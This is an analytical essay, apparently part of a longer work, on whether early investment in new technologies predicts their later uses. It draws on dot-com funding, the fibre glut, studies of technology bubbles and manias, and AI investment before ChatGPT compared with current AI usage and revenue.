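In the late 1990s many internet firms sold toys, pet food and groceries below cost to establish themselves, as reactor makers had done with power stations in the 1960s. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, quote the head of the online toy shop eToys as saying that it was losing money "on purpose, to build our brand". The retail chain Toys "R" Us could take in as much in one day as eToys did in all of 1999. The stock market still valued eToys at $7.7 billion in February 2000, about a third more than Toys "R" Us, but eToys closed in March 2001.

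Such failures made the dot-com boom famous for waste, but investors were right that the internet would matter and that people would shop on it. Yet they put large sums into business marketplaces and long-distance fibre, which mostly proved poor investments, and almost nothing into search advertising or social networks.

### Where the money went

American venture funds invested about $180 billion between 1998 and 2000, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *U.S. venture capital investment, by industry and Internet-related* (2008). About $133 billion (74 per cent) went to internet-related companies, which had received less than $2 billion in 1995. Communications companies received 25 per cent of all venture money over the three years, software companies 22 per cent, and retailing and media companies 18 per cent.

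A press release from the National Venture Capital Association, reprinted in GoPride's *Venture Capital Investments Increase 266%* (2000), divides the internet money more finely:

| Share of internet-related venture money | First quarter of 1999 | First quarter of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Business-to-business | 20% | 28% |
| Business-to-consumer | 17% | 19% |
| Communications and infrastructure | 27% | 30% |
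| Services and other | 36% | 23% |
| Total, $ billion | 3.2 | 17.1 |

The list has no separate category for portals (sites such as Yahoo that gathered news, email and search on one page), search, social networks or streaming. Categories also varied greatly between surveys, so any investment share from this period is only a rough guide. CNNfn's *Record year for VC* (2001) put e-commerce at 1 per cent of internet-related investment in 2000, roughly $0.6 billion. But Buyouts' *US venture capitalists continue to fund companies at near record levels* (2000) gives $18 billion for "e-commerce & content" in the middle six months of 2000.

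Internet companies also raised money on the stock market. WilmerHale's *Internet IPOs Conclude a Sensational Year in 1999* counts 289 internet-related companies that went public in 1999, raising $24.7 billion, up from 42 companies and $2 billion the year before. Online retailers dominated these offerings early in 1999, but by the second half of the year, according to WilmerHale, investors preferred network equipment, e-commerce software and business marketplaces. InternetNews' *Only Infrastructure Players Need Apply* lists only five internet-related companies that went public in November 2000, three in fibre optics and two in wireless.

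Investment in radio became a better guide to its uses once companies saw households buying sets. Dot-com investors also changed course within months, but they moved from consumer retail, which later became enormous, to fibre just before it collapsed. In 2001 venture funds lost 38 per cent on telecommunications and 28 per cent on internet ventures, according to Hellmann and Puri (2002), in *Venture Capital and the Internet Bubble*. Later investment is a better guide than earlier investment only if investors have since learned something about how the technology is used, and in 2000 they had mostly learned that online retailers were losing money.

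### The leaders of 2010 and 2020

Company accounts give a simple measure of which internet businesses did best. The 2010 figure for Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents out computing power over the internet, is an analysts' estimate.

| Revenue, $ billion | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, apart from cloud computing | 34 | 341 |
| Amazon's cloud computing | 0.5 | 45 |
| Google (later Alphabet), mostly advertising | 29 | 183 |
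| Facebook | 2 | 86 |
| Netflix | 2 | 25 |

Investors funded online retail early, and it succeeded. Amazon raised $8 million from a venture fund in 1996 and $54 million from its first share sale in 1997, and the auction site eBay went public in 1998. Most of Amazon's early money came later, from about $2 billion of bonds, which the venture and share-sale figures don't include. Many other online retailers failed, including eToys and the general store Value America.

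Investors were also right that advertising would pay for much of the internet. American online advertising came to nearly $2 billion in the first quarter of 2000, more than in all of 1998 (IAB, 2000). Goldfarb and Kirsch note that in February 2000 the stock market valued a Yahoo customer at three times as much as an Amazon customer, because investors expected advertising to be less competitive than retail and so more profitable. That was a good forecast about advertising, but Yahoo was the wrong company to bet on, since its 2010 revenue was about $6 billion, roughly a fifth of Google's.

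Several other uses of the internet failed at first, and later companies revived them. Webvan spent about $1 billion on grocery delivery and closed in 2001, and Instacart began offering it in 2012. Pets.com closed in 2000, but Chewy, another online pet shop, had about $7 billion in sales in 2020. The Digital Entertainment Network made shows for the web and shut down in 2000, when most American homes with internet access still used dial-up. Netflix began streaming in 2007.

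Web hosting, in which firms such as Exodus ran other companies' websites from large data centres, was a forerunner of cloud computing. During the boom, analysts at Merrill Lynch expected hosting and content delivery to create more than $70 billion of stock-market value by 2003, according to InternetNews' *IPOs Steal the Show*. Exodus filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Amazon, which later led the cloud business, started selling computing power in 2006. Records that sort early investment by its stated purpose would have listed the money invested in Amazon under retail, so it would not count as investment in cloud computing.

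Business marketplaces, websites where companies could buy supplies from one another, are harder to classify. In 1999 investors valued one, VerticalNet, at 309 times its yearly revenue. Most of these sites never became important. One exception, Alibaba, began as a business marketplace in China in 1999 but later earned most of its money from consumer shopping.

Search advertising and social networks hardly appear in the funding data. Google raised $25 million from two venture funds in June 1999, about 0.06 per cent of that year's internet-related venture money. Search supplied around 1 per cent of American online advertising revenue in 2000 and nearly half by 2010. As with radio broadcasting, the business already existed on a small scale, since GoTo.com had been selling places in its search results since 1998. SixDegrees, an early social network, opened in 1997 and closed within about four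 years, and Facebook didn't exist until 2004. Google's case also shows that a sector's share of investment can be misleading even when investors choose well, because Google needed so little money that the two funds' choice barely affected the totals.

The association's categories allow a rough comparison of early investment with later revenue. Excluding infrastructure, 40 per cent of the money invested in early 2000 went to business-to-business firms, 27 per cent to consumer firms and 33 per cent to services and other. If Amazon, eBay and Netflix count as consumer firms, and Google, Yahoo and Facebook as services, then consumer firms received 55 per cent of the six companies' combined 2010 revenue of about $83 billion. Measured against these revenue shares, the early investment shares have a log score of 1.21, slightly worse than the 1.10 for an even three-way split (lower is better).

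This comparison is unfair to the investors because it leaves out firms that sold to other businesses. But those firms would have needed about 40 per cent of all the revenue for the early division of investment to predict revenue better than an even split, and Salesforce, one of the largest, took in less than $2 billion. The score also favours the investors in one respect, because it counts money for "services" as a forecast of search and social networks, though hardly any of it went to either.

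### What happened to ordinary dot-coms

Famous successes and failures are a poor guide to the typical internet firm. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) starts from 1,142 business proposals sent to one venture fund in the north-eastern United States. Most of these firms never received venture capital, so the sample isn't limited to those that investors liked. The paper excludes firms that did not rely on the internet for revenue or never launched a website with something to sell, which leaves 788.

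The researchers counted a firm as a survivor if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the original service in 2004. By that definition, 48 per cent of the firms survived. The researchers dated closures mostly from the Internet Archive's saved copies of websites. About 14 per cent of the firms closed each year after 1999, compared with 15 per cent of carmakers a year in 1900–09 and 18 per cent a year in 1910–19. About 10 per cent of tyre makers closed each year before 1921, and 30 per cent closed in that year's shakeout. By these standards, dot-coms survived about as well as firms in other young industries.

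Firms that had raised money were no more likely to survive than firms that had not, and the amount raised made no measurable difference. Goldfarb and colleagues also examined the 138 firms that had each raised more than $3 million and together raised $2.9 billion. Half had closed by 2004, and another 17 had been sold or gone public. Investments in these 86 firms lost about 44 per cent a year. Even if the other 52 had eventually done as well as the 17, the whole group would have returned only 11 per cent a year.

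Goldfarb and colleagues blame the "get big fast" strategy of spending heavily to win customers before rivals can. Its supporters drew on theories of increasing returns like Arthur's, but a pet shop gains much less from being large than a telephone network does.

A model in the paper shows how investors could have adopted this strategy without good evidence. Each fund gets a private and unreliable hint about whether a business needs to be large or small. It can see what other funds have chosen but not yet how their investments turned out. In the paper's example, after five funds in a row choose a large investment, the sixth does the same even if its own hint suggests the business should be small. Later funds learn nothing from its choice, so the belief that the business needs to be large can last until results arrive. For online retailers, the results arrived after Christmas 1999, when sales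 had doubled or trebled from the year before but profits had not appeared.

Hellmann and Puri suggest another reason for the excess: start-up successes usually become apparent sooner than failures. Funds made many internet investments within a year or two, and winners such as Amazon and eBay emerged quickly, so people may have taken the winners' returns as typical before most of the losses were visible.

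### Did investors back too few small firms?

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that the "get big fast" strategy concentrated money in too few firms and discouraged people who might have started smaller ones. They suggest that investors could have funded many small grocery services trying different methods in different cities, instead of a single large one like Webvan.

There is fairly good evidence that funds made overly large bets. The average internet investment almost quadrupled between early 1996 and the summer of 2000, after adjusting for inflation, and the extra money didn't improve survival. But averages can mislead in venture capital, where a few enormous successes supply most of the profit. The researchers calculated that one firm returning about $10 billion, as Amazon, eBay or Yahoo did, would have given the 138 well-funded firms a normal venture return. Amazon had also tried to get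 big fast, so the strategy could have been wrong for most firms but right for a few. That possibility can't be ruled out from a sample without such a large success.

The claim that too few firms entered is weaker. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that their only empirical evidence for it is the survival rate, which should have been high if competition was thin. But a website can cost very little to run, so its owner may continue long after a carmaker with the same prospects would have closed. Goldfarb and Kirsch also estimate that about 50,000 dot-coms were founded between 1998 and 2002, though particular markets could still have had too few competitors. Groceries may be one such market. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, describes how FreshDirect outlasted Webvan by expanding patiently from one site in Queens, New York. Testing the idea properly would require finding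 people who decided not to start a company, and such people leave few records.

### The fibre glut

In 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that telecommunications companies had spent $35 billion in two years laying about 100 million miles of optical fibre around the world. Many of the companies relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it roughly 25,000 times in four years. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but afterwards it only doubled each year, a sixteenfold increase in four years. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traced the claim to WorldCom's network company UUNet, which had reportedly counted its capacity as traffic. Odlyzko, the mathematician who studied the Railway Mania, was among the first to question the figure.

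All the estimates suggest that little of the fibre was in use. Dreazen gives 2.7 per cent for the United States in 2002, Deseret News gives 5 per cent, and Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) cites a Merrill Lynch figure of less than 9 per cent worldwide. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* explains that people were confusing different measures, such as the number of unused strands and the amount of traffic on working ones. The unused share also exaggerates the waste, because digging up a street is expensive and a company that needs a few strands may sensibly bury many more for later.

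Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, doubts that American companies built too many routes. By 2001 the country had 19 national networks, but more than half of the growth came from companies leasing or swapping space on each other's lines. Only three newcomers, Qwest, Level 3 and Williams, had built major networks of their own. But he counts miles of route, and each route can hold any number of strands, so companies could have built a reasonable number of routes and still laid far more fibre than anyone needed.

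Investors in long-distance networks did very badly. The price of network capacity fell by an average of 65 per cent a year for two years, to about an eighth of its starting level, and most of the long-distance carriers went bankrupt. Level 3's shares lost more than 95 per cent of their value, but in 2002 a group led by Warren Buffett put $500 million into the company, which helped it buy weaker rivals. It acquired Williams's former network in 2005 and Global Crossing, another casualty of the crash, in 2011. Netflix hired Level 3 in 2010 to deliver its streaming video. Level 3's early shareholders had thus helped pay for a network that later carried streaming video, but few of them still owned shares when they could have profited from it.

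Other buyers included universities and mobile phone companies, which needed to connect their masts. *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the share of American research institutions with a dark fibre link to their internet provider, a cable they could equip themselves, rose from 29 per cent in 2005 to 47 per cent in 2011. Much of the boom's fibre was still unused more than a decade later, yet companies installed 19 million miles of new fibre in 2011, the most since 2000. Much of the new cable went to buildings and places that the old networks did not reach. Deseret News had reported in 2001 that long-distance lines stood idle while homes and businesses lacked fast local connections.

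As in the Railway Mania, investors correctly expected traffic to grow enormously but misjudged when, and later owners and users got most of the benefit. Like Edison's power stations, fibre served uses its builders had not foreseen, but it needed costly local connections before most people could benefit.

### What users had to invent

Fast connections were not enough either, because firms still had to find profitable uses for them. In Digitopoly's *Private Returns on Technology Adoption*, the economist Shane Greenstein describes research with Bresnahan and Pai-Ling Yin on this kind of complementary invention in consumer technologies such as the web and smartphones. They distinguished incremental work, such as a shop adding an app, from novel work that creates a new kind of service or changes who leads a market.

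Researchers classified 2,400 leading websites and apps from 2013 and estimated the private value of each, meaning what its owner gained. Incremental work produced only about 6 per cent of the total. Even if incremental work had produced all the value of the smaller sites they could not observe, its share would have been below 18 per cent. Retail and four media and entertainment industries accounted for 97 per cent of the value from novel work, and targeted advertising contributed most. Health care and most of manufacturing were absent.

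Incremental work usually preserved the existing order, as it mostly did in radio. In a study of more than 2,000 American stations, those with more listeners in 1993, before going online, also had larger online audiences twenty years later. A forecaster who counted how many firms had adopted the internet would have learned little about where the large gains would be.

The industries in the study are similar to the ones investors favoured in early 1999, before they turned to business marketplaces and fibre. That suggests the early dot-com investors judged the internet's uses better than their losses imply. The evidence is limited, though, because a sample of consumer websites and apps will over-represent media and retail relative to business software, and it doesn't measure savings inside firms that used the internet to run their operations.

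The study measures the value that firms gained, not what they spent, and investment records also omit much of that spending. Netflix, for example, needed more than seven years to work out how to stream video reliably to large numbers of people. It paid for much of that work with money from its DVD rental business, so counts of venture funding and share sales from the boom don't include it.

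## Do studies of many technologies agree with the case histories?

Steam, electricity, radio, computing and the internet all succeeded, and a few famous successes can't show how often early investment is misleading. Some researchers have instead compared dozens or hundreds of technologies. As in the case histories, they found that investors in a promising technology often pay too much and lose heavily when prices fall. But most of this work measures share prices, so it gives little evidence on whether the money went to the uses that later dominated.

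### Which technologies attract bubbles

Goldfarb and Kirsch started from a list of innovations rather than a list of bubbles, so that they could compare technologies that had a bubble with those that didn't. They took 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 from research on "long waves", economic cycles that last for decades. For each, they used newspapers and histories to work out what investors expected and whether share prices had risen steeply and then fallen. After settling on an explanation, they tested it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery.

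Goldfarb and Kirsch conclude that four conditions make a bubble more likely. The first is that people are unsure how anyone will make money from the technology. The second is that investors can buy shares in "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend on that technology. The third is that investors come to believe the same persuasive story, often after a public event such as Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic, which set off 127 share offerings by aviation companies. The fourth is that inexperienced investors are entering the market. Goldfarb and Kirsch judged this partly by how many months an average worker needed to earn the price of an average share. Bubbles sometimes form when few of these conditions hold, and sometimes all four hold without a bubble forming.

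Uncertainty about where profits will come from can increase total investment. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting, home receivers or transmitting equipment. People who believed in any of the three could find a company to back, which raised demand for radio shares. By contrast, investors had little reason to fund Bell's rivals in the telephone business once the US Supreme Court had upheld his patent claims. Total investment may therefore be large because investors are making competing guesses about a technology, or small only because a single firm controls it.

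Speculators also prefer technologies that ordinary people can see and understand, whether or not those are the most profitable. The laser became essential to telecommunications without ever having a boom and bust, so a forecaster who ranked technologies by stock market excitement would have missed it.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if many new investors were arriving and an identifiable story was circulating. Both are also among the four conditions they link to bubbles, so that link is partly true by definition. A fairer test would be whether new investors and identifiable stories also predict booms and busts in general.

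Comparing the same technology in two cities gives more convincing evidence. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve electric arc lamps. Wealthy local people financed his company and mostly kept their shares, which rarely traded. London's stock exchange listed small companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay. In the first five months of 1882, new British electrical companies registered with authorised capital of £9 million. Then in mid-May shares in the British Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days, an episode with no equivalent in Cleveland. The cities differed in other ways, but investors in both were backing the same lighting system, so the amount of speculation must have depended on more than the technology's prospects.

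### How often booms end in busts

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, which found about 200 booms that required physical construction. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. The Railway Mania, after which British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value in five years, looks fairly typical.

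The 58 per cent figure describes only the busts. If about 150 of the 200 booms ended in a bust, and half of those lost at least 58 per cent, then about 75 of the 200 booms, or three in eight, had a fall that large. The cases are probably not independent, since a general crash can end several booms at once, so the margin of error on "three in four" is probably wider than the six percentage points or so that 200 independent cases would give. The definitions matter more, because the rate could change considerably depending on how large a rise counts as a boom and how large a fall counts as a bust, and Warren and Gildea state neither.

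A bust doesn't show that the technology was unimportant, or even that its earliest investors lost money. A share that quadruples and then falls by 58 per cent is worth 68 per cent more than at the start. Counting busts also doesn't distinguish British bicycle makers in the 1890s from American nuclear power in the 1970s, both of which are among Warren and Gildea's examples. Bicycles went on to become everyday transport for millions of people, whereas American utilities stopped ordering reactors for about thirty years.

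Deutsche Bank's analysts used a smaller sample to look for warning signs. 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes their study of 19 technologies over more than 200 years, from railways to semiconductors. They checked five signs:

- The technology's leading shares have doubled in two years.
- Those shares have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 per cent over the same period.
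- The ratio of share prices to average past profits is more than 1.5 times its own 20-year average.
- An index weighted towards the largest of the leading companies has beaten an equally weighted one by 25 per cent in two years.
- The number of leading companies has doubled in three years.

By late 2026 AI shares showed three of the five signs. They had doubled, beaten the market and become expensive relative to past profits. In earlier cycles with three signs, the median fall from peak to trough was 67 per cent. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, reports that the analysts also wrote that history does not necessarily point to an imminent crash.

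The three signs that AI shares show are weaker evidence than they look. Shares that double in two years will usually also have beaten the market and become expensive, so the signs largely overlap. Sorting 19 technologies by how many signs they showed also leaves few in each group. And if the analysts chose their thresholds after looking at these 19 histories, the thresholds will fit those histories better than they fit the next technology. Goldfarb and Kirsch's second sample guards against that problem.

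Deutsche Bank's results on timing cover only information technologies. Shares tied to these technologies beat the market by a median of roughly 10 to 28 per cent a year in the first five years. They peaked relative to the market after about 5.4 years and had lost half of that relative gain by the tenth year. According to 中财网's *200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026), the 5.4-year figure is the median of only seven technologies, and for AI the bank counts from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

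The choice of starting date can shift such a forecast by years. The predicted peak for business computing would differ by eight years depending on whether the count starts in 1951, when J. Lyons first costed its bakery products by computer, or in 1959, when IBM announced the 1401. The bank's analysts are also predicting when shares will peak, and they warn that the technology may follow a different timetable. They think AI shares could be late in their rise while AI itself is still at an early stage. Railway shares, for example, peaked in 1845, before most railway traffic came.

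The bank also found that AI-related companies make up about 30 per cent of the value of the 100 largest American companies, down from 37 per cent in 2025. Among general-purpose technologies, only railways have had a larger share, at nearly 80 per cent, when the economy was much less varied. These figures show how strongly investors believe in a technology, but not which uses they are counting on.

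### Patents as an earlier signal

Patents are closer to the question because each one describes an invention and, often, what it is for. Petralia gives the share of American patents in each broad field:

| Share of US patents | 1850 | 1870 | 1890 | 1900 | 1920 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronic | 1.1% | 1.6% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Chemical | 10.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 8.9% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
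| Mechanical | 39.6% | 33.6% | 38.5% | 37.9% | 40.3% | 36.1% |

The electrical share quadrupled between 1870 and 1890, when motors still supplied less than 1 per cent of the power for factory machinery. Anyone following these figures could have seen that electricity was becoming important before most manufacturers used it. But the share fell between 1890 and 1900, just as factory electrification was getting under way, and a forecaster could easily have concluded that electricity was becoming less important. People at the time also didn't have these categories, because the patent office reclassified the old patents later.

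Growth in patenting may help predict which technology will matter, but it doesn't show what the technology will be used for. To learn more about uses, researchers have tested how widely inventors in other fields draw on a technology, with mixed results. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity was not general-purpose, but they looked only at patents held by companies with publicly traded shares in the 1920s, which left out independent inventors and private firms. Hall and Trajtenberg's measures, published in 2006, did not fully identify computing and communications as general-purpose either. But in 2012 Feldman and Yoon found that a patented method of recombining genes had the traits expected of a general-purpose technology.

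Forecasters relying on citations would also have to wait years for later inventors to cite a patent. Petralia's measures avoid this wait by using patents from the same period. He also compared American counties between 1860 and 1930, and found that the spread of electrical invention raised wages and income per person. He allows for some other influences, such as mineral deposits, but growing places may have attracted inventors, so it is hard to be sure which caused which. The result covers electrical technology as a whole, so it can't show whether lighting, motors or streetcars produced the gains.

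### Could manias still do some good?

Even a bad forecast can have useful results. In *Kindleberger Cycles*, Morck (2021) argues that stock market manias may benefit society even though many investors lose money. The title refers to economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who described a recurring cycle of manias, panics and crashes.

Morck reports that companies typically earn 10 to 15 per cent a year on their research, while society as a whole earns well over 40 per cent. Companies therefore turn down many projects that would be worthwhile for society. Governments usually respond with patents and subsidies, but Morck doubts that either works well. Strong patents can block later inventions that build on the patented one, and officials have difficulty predicting which projects will succeed.

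A mania can fill the gap because nobody knows how to value a radically new technology. Morck calls the problem "procedurally transcomputational", meaning that an equation for the value exists but nobody can find the numbers to put into it. Investors therefore copy people who seem to be succeeding. Their purchases raise prices, which attracts more buyers, and money reaches projects that a careful investor would refuse. The technology remains after the crash, as electric power grids did after their investors lost their wealth in 1929. Copying is especially useful for networks such as the telephone, where each user's benefit depends on other people joining.

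The argument depends on how many projects greatly benefit society and how much damage the crash does, as an invented example shows. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will return $80 million to its investors but $200 million to society, investors included. Careful investors refuse it. In a mania, investors overestimate their return by half, expect $120 million and fund it. They lose $20 million, but society as a whole gains $100 million. They would also fund a project with the same cost that returns $80 million to them and only $90 million to society, a net loss to society of $10 million. If these are the only two kinds of project, society gains from the mania as long as more than 9 per cent are of the first kind. If the crash also does $30 million of damage per project, the figure rises to 36 per cent. Morck recognises the importance of this damage and suggests that less borrowing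 during manias would help confine crashes to the stock market.

The main weakness in his case is that the high social returns he cites are returns on research, but much of the money in a mania pays for other things, such as railway track, unused fibre or pet food sold below cost. Some of that spending has wider benefits, but there is little reason to assume they are as large. Equipment may also wear out before its best use arrives, as many early power stations did.

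The money may not go where it is most needed, either. One study that Morck cites found that the social return on research exceeded the private return by 90 percentage points or more in pharmaceuticals, but hardly at all in general machinery. A mania would do the most good in fields where this gap is large. But if Goldfarb and Kirsch are right, speculators choose technologies with a good story and shares to buy, and neither is a sign of a large social return. In Morck's favour, the social return on listed companies' research was, by his figures, still 60 per cent or more after money had flooded in during the late 1990s.

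London's electric lighting is a counterexample. After the crash, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the adoption of electric light. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that London still had little electric lighting well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York were already lit, and that British firms lost the chance to learn from experience. Investors in Cleveland had financed the same technology without a mania.

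Morck also points out that mania-prone stock markets financed the early industrialisation of every large rich economy, including Germany and Japan. That fits his theory, but fast growth may itself attract speculators. His argument is plausible for some manias, especially those that fund research or lasting networks. If he is right, society would lose less from wasted investment, but the investment wouldn't predict a technology's uses any better.

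### What would answer the question directly

A direct test of whether early investment predicts uses would require log scores like those for street railways and electric power, with outcomes measured ten, twenty and thirty years later. It would have to cover many technologies, including ones that failed. Goldfarb and Kirsch's list is only partly suitable, because historians had already judged its innovations to be major. The technical magazines of a given year might provide a better list. A researcher could then count how often early investment predicted uses better than an even split did.

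If early investment beats an even split for 65 per cent of technologies, a study would need about 85 technologies to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this from coin-tossing at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Goldfarb and Kirsch examined 88. In a study of only 19, early investment would have to beat an even split for at least 15 to reach the same significance level.

Investment in past technologies is harder to trace than the technologies themselves. Goldfarb and Kirsch had no comprehensive database of share prices for the years when the telephone and steel industries were new, so they built some indices from original records. There is even less evidence for companies like Brush's in Cleveland, whose shares seldom traded. Digitised newspapers made Goldfarb and Kirsch's study possible, and researchers could also use them to find out what promoters said a technology was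 for. For recent technologies, job advertisements might show which occupations were adopting them.

Figures for spending on each use would still have to come from company accounts, where the cost of infrastructure such as power stations doesn't divide neatly between uses.

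## Did AI investment before 2022 predict what AI is used for now?

For AI, unlike most older technologies, researchers sorted investment by area as investors made it. Stanford University's annual AI Index gives figures for private investment in AI companies, which allow a small test of whether investors favoured today's leading uses before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They mostly did not, and between 2017 and 2021 they put more than twice as much money into self-driving vehicles as into language, and more than three times as much into medicine as into language.

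### Where the money went

| Private AI investment, $ billion | Jan 2018 to Oct 2019 | 2020 | 2017 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 7.7 | 4.5 | 18.6 |
| Drug discovery (last column: all medicine) | 4.7 | 13.8 | 28.9 |
| Face recognition | 4.7 | not in top ten | 7.5 |
| Language | not in top five | fifth, under 4.1 | 8.5 |
| All areas | about 78 | over 40 | about 240 |

The columns come, in order, from AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019), AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022). They don't form a single series, because the headings changed and the minimum funding for a company to be included rose from $400,000 in the first two editions to $1.5 million in the 2022 edition. The drug figures in the first two columns and the $11.3 billion that the 2022 edition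 gives for medicine in 2021 add up to $29.8 billion. That is more than the 2022 edition's five-year total for all of medicine, so the editions must have counted or sorted some companies differently.

Rankings could also change for reasons that had little to do with AI's prospects. Investment in drug discovery was about 4.5 times as high in 2020 as in 2019. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the pandemic was part of the reason. Education came third that year, with $4.1 billion, largely because of one Chinese online teaching company.

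The 2022 edition's category for language, "NLP (natural language processing), Customer Support", received 3.5 per cent of the five-year total, slightly less than the 4 per cent it would have received if the money had been split evenly among the edition's 25 areas. Almost half of the language money arrived in 2021, so investors were becoming more interested. They were losing interest in face recognition, whose share fell from 6 per cent in the 2019 edition to 2 per cent of the money for 2021. But medicine, data management and financial technology still led in 2022, according to Fintech News' *Stanford* (2023).

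### What people use AI for now

The most common uses are everyday ones. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, mostly for practical guidance, writing and finding information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at 29 per cent of messages in June 2025, and writing and finding information at 24 per cent each. Tutoring alone made up about 10 per cent. Only 4.2 per cent of messages were about programming, and 73 per cent were unrelated to work, according to Harvard D3. The share of consumer messages related to work fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

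These figures leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the figures probably understate business and technical use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

Anthropic's users do more programming. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), computer and mathematical tasks account for 35 per cent of conversations on the Claude website. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations by what Claude produced, and only about a sixth produced code or other technical work. That count excludes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which many programmers now use instead.

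Programming matters much more when measured by spending. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Claude Code at more than $2.5 billion of Anthropic's $14 billion run-rate revenue in February 2026, or about 18 per cent. Run-rate revenue projects a recent period's sales over a whole year. Coding's true share is probably higher, since companies also write code with Claude through other products. By contrast, Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026) reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Claude's business version who doesn't write code.

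Computing costs help explain why message counts and spending differ. In Anthropic's June data, a work conversation about building an app uses more than three times the median number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Building an app therefore takes at least 15 times as much processing as an explanation, but each counts as one conversation.

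Evidence on economic effect is weaker, and little of it is broken down by use. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 per cent reported cost savings of less than 10 per cent from AI. Cost savings don't capture new products or better work. For coding, Anthropic used prices in freelance job postings to estimate that the value of a typical Claude Code task rose by about 25 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. This estimate reflects what similar work would cost to buy, not how much more users produced. Small gains at first don't prove that the eventual effect will be small, as was the case with factory electrification.

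### Scoring the forecast

Medicine received 46 per cent of the combined investment in four uses of AI in 2017–21, self-driving vehicles 29 per cent, language 13 per cent and face recognition 12 per cent. A log score can test how well these shares predict each use's share of revenue now. Nobody publishes revenue for all four on the same basis, but a rough figure is enough. If language earns more than about 49 per cent of the four uses' combined revenue, the investment shares score worse than a forecast of 25 per cent for each, however the other three divide the rest.

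Language almost certainly passes that threshold. Anthropic's run-rate revenue alone was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Even if no other company sold a language model, the other three areas would need to earn more than $85 billion a year combined for the forecast to hold. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, gives more than half a million rides a week. At an assumed $20 a ride, that is roughly $0.5 billion a year.

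Run-rate figures can be misleading when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic actually earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Doubling the 2026 figure gives about $33 billion a year. The other three areas would then need to earn about $34 billion, which is still a lot for businesses such as driverless taxis and face recognition, though the margin is uncertain because the medical heading is so broad.

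The test is biased against the early investors because the usage studies cover only chatbots and coding tools. They leave out, for example, banks that use AI to detect fraud and shops that use it to recommend clothes. Financial technology and retail received about $25 billion and $22 billion in 2017–21, and some of that money may have paid for systems that now work well but fall outside these studies. So although the evidence shows that investors underrated language, it doesn't show that they overrated everything else.

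### Did the early favourites fail or come late?

Self-driving cars came late, and many of their backers lost money. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise before it stopped funding driverless taxis there in December 2024. Waymo built a large service, but it began as a Google project in 2009 and took no outside investment until 2020, so figures for private investment in start-ups leave out most of what its owner spent in its first decade. As with steam in Boulton's time, people who predicted the use were right, but it took longer than most of them expected.

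It is too early to judge AI drug discovery, as it was to judge factory electricity in 1900. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine began dosing patients in a Phase 3 trial of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. Phase 3 is the large test that usually precedes approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. By then, investors who backed the field in 2020 would have waited about ten years for a first approved product of this kind, which is a normal delay in the drug industry.

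Face recognition is a different case because the technology already worked when investors funded it. People now use it to unlock phones, and governments use it at borders and in policing. Its small share of later investment could mean that investors lost faith or that the main companies no longer needed much money, but the Index doesn't show which.

### Who paid for language models before ChatGPT

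The AI Index has no heading for companies that build general language models, but their announcements give a rough total for their funding. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk and others. It later said it had actually received about $130 million in donations. Its founders wanted to develop AI that would benefit humanity, but they named no product. Their early projects included a robot hand, a system that played the video game Dota 2, and language models.

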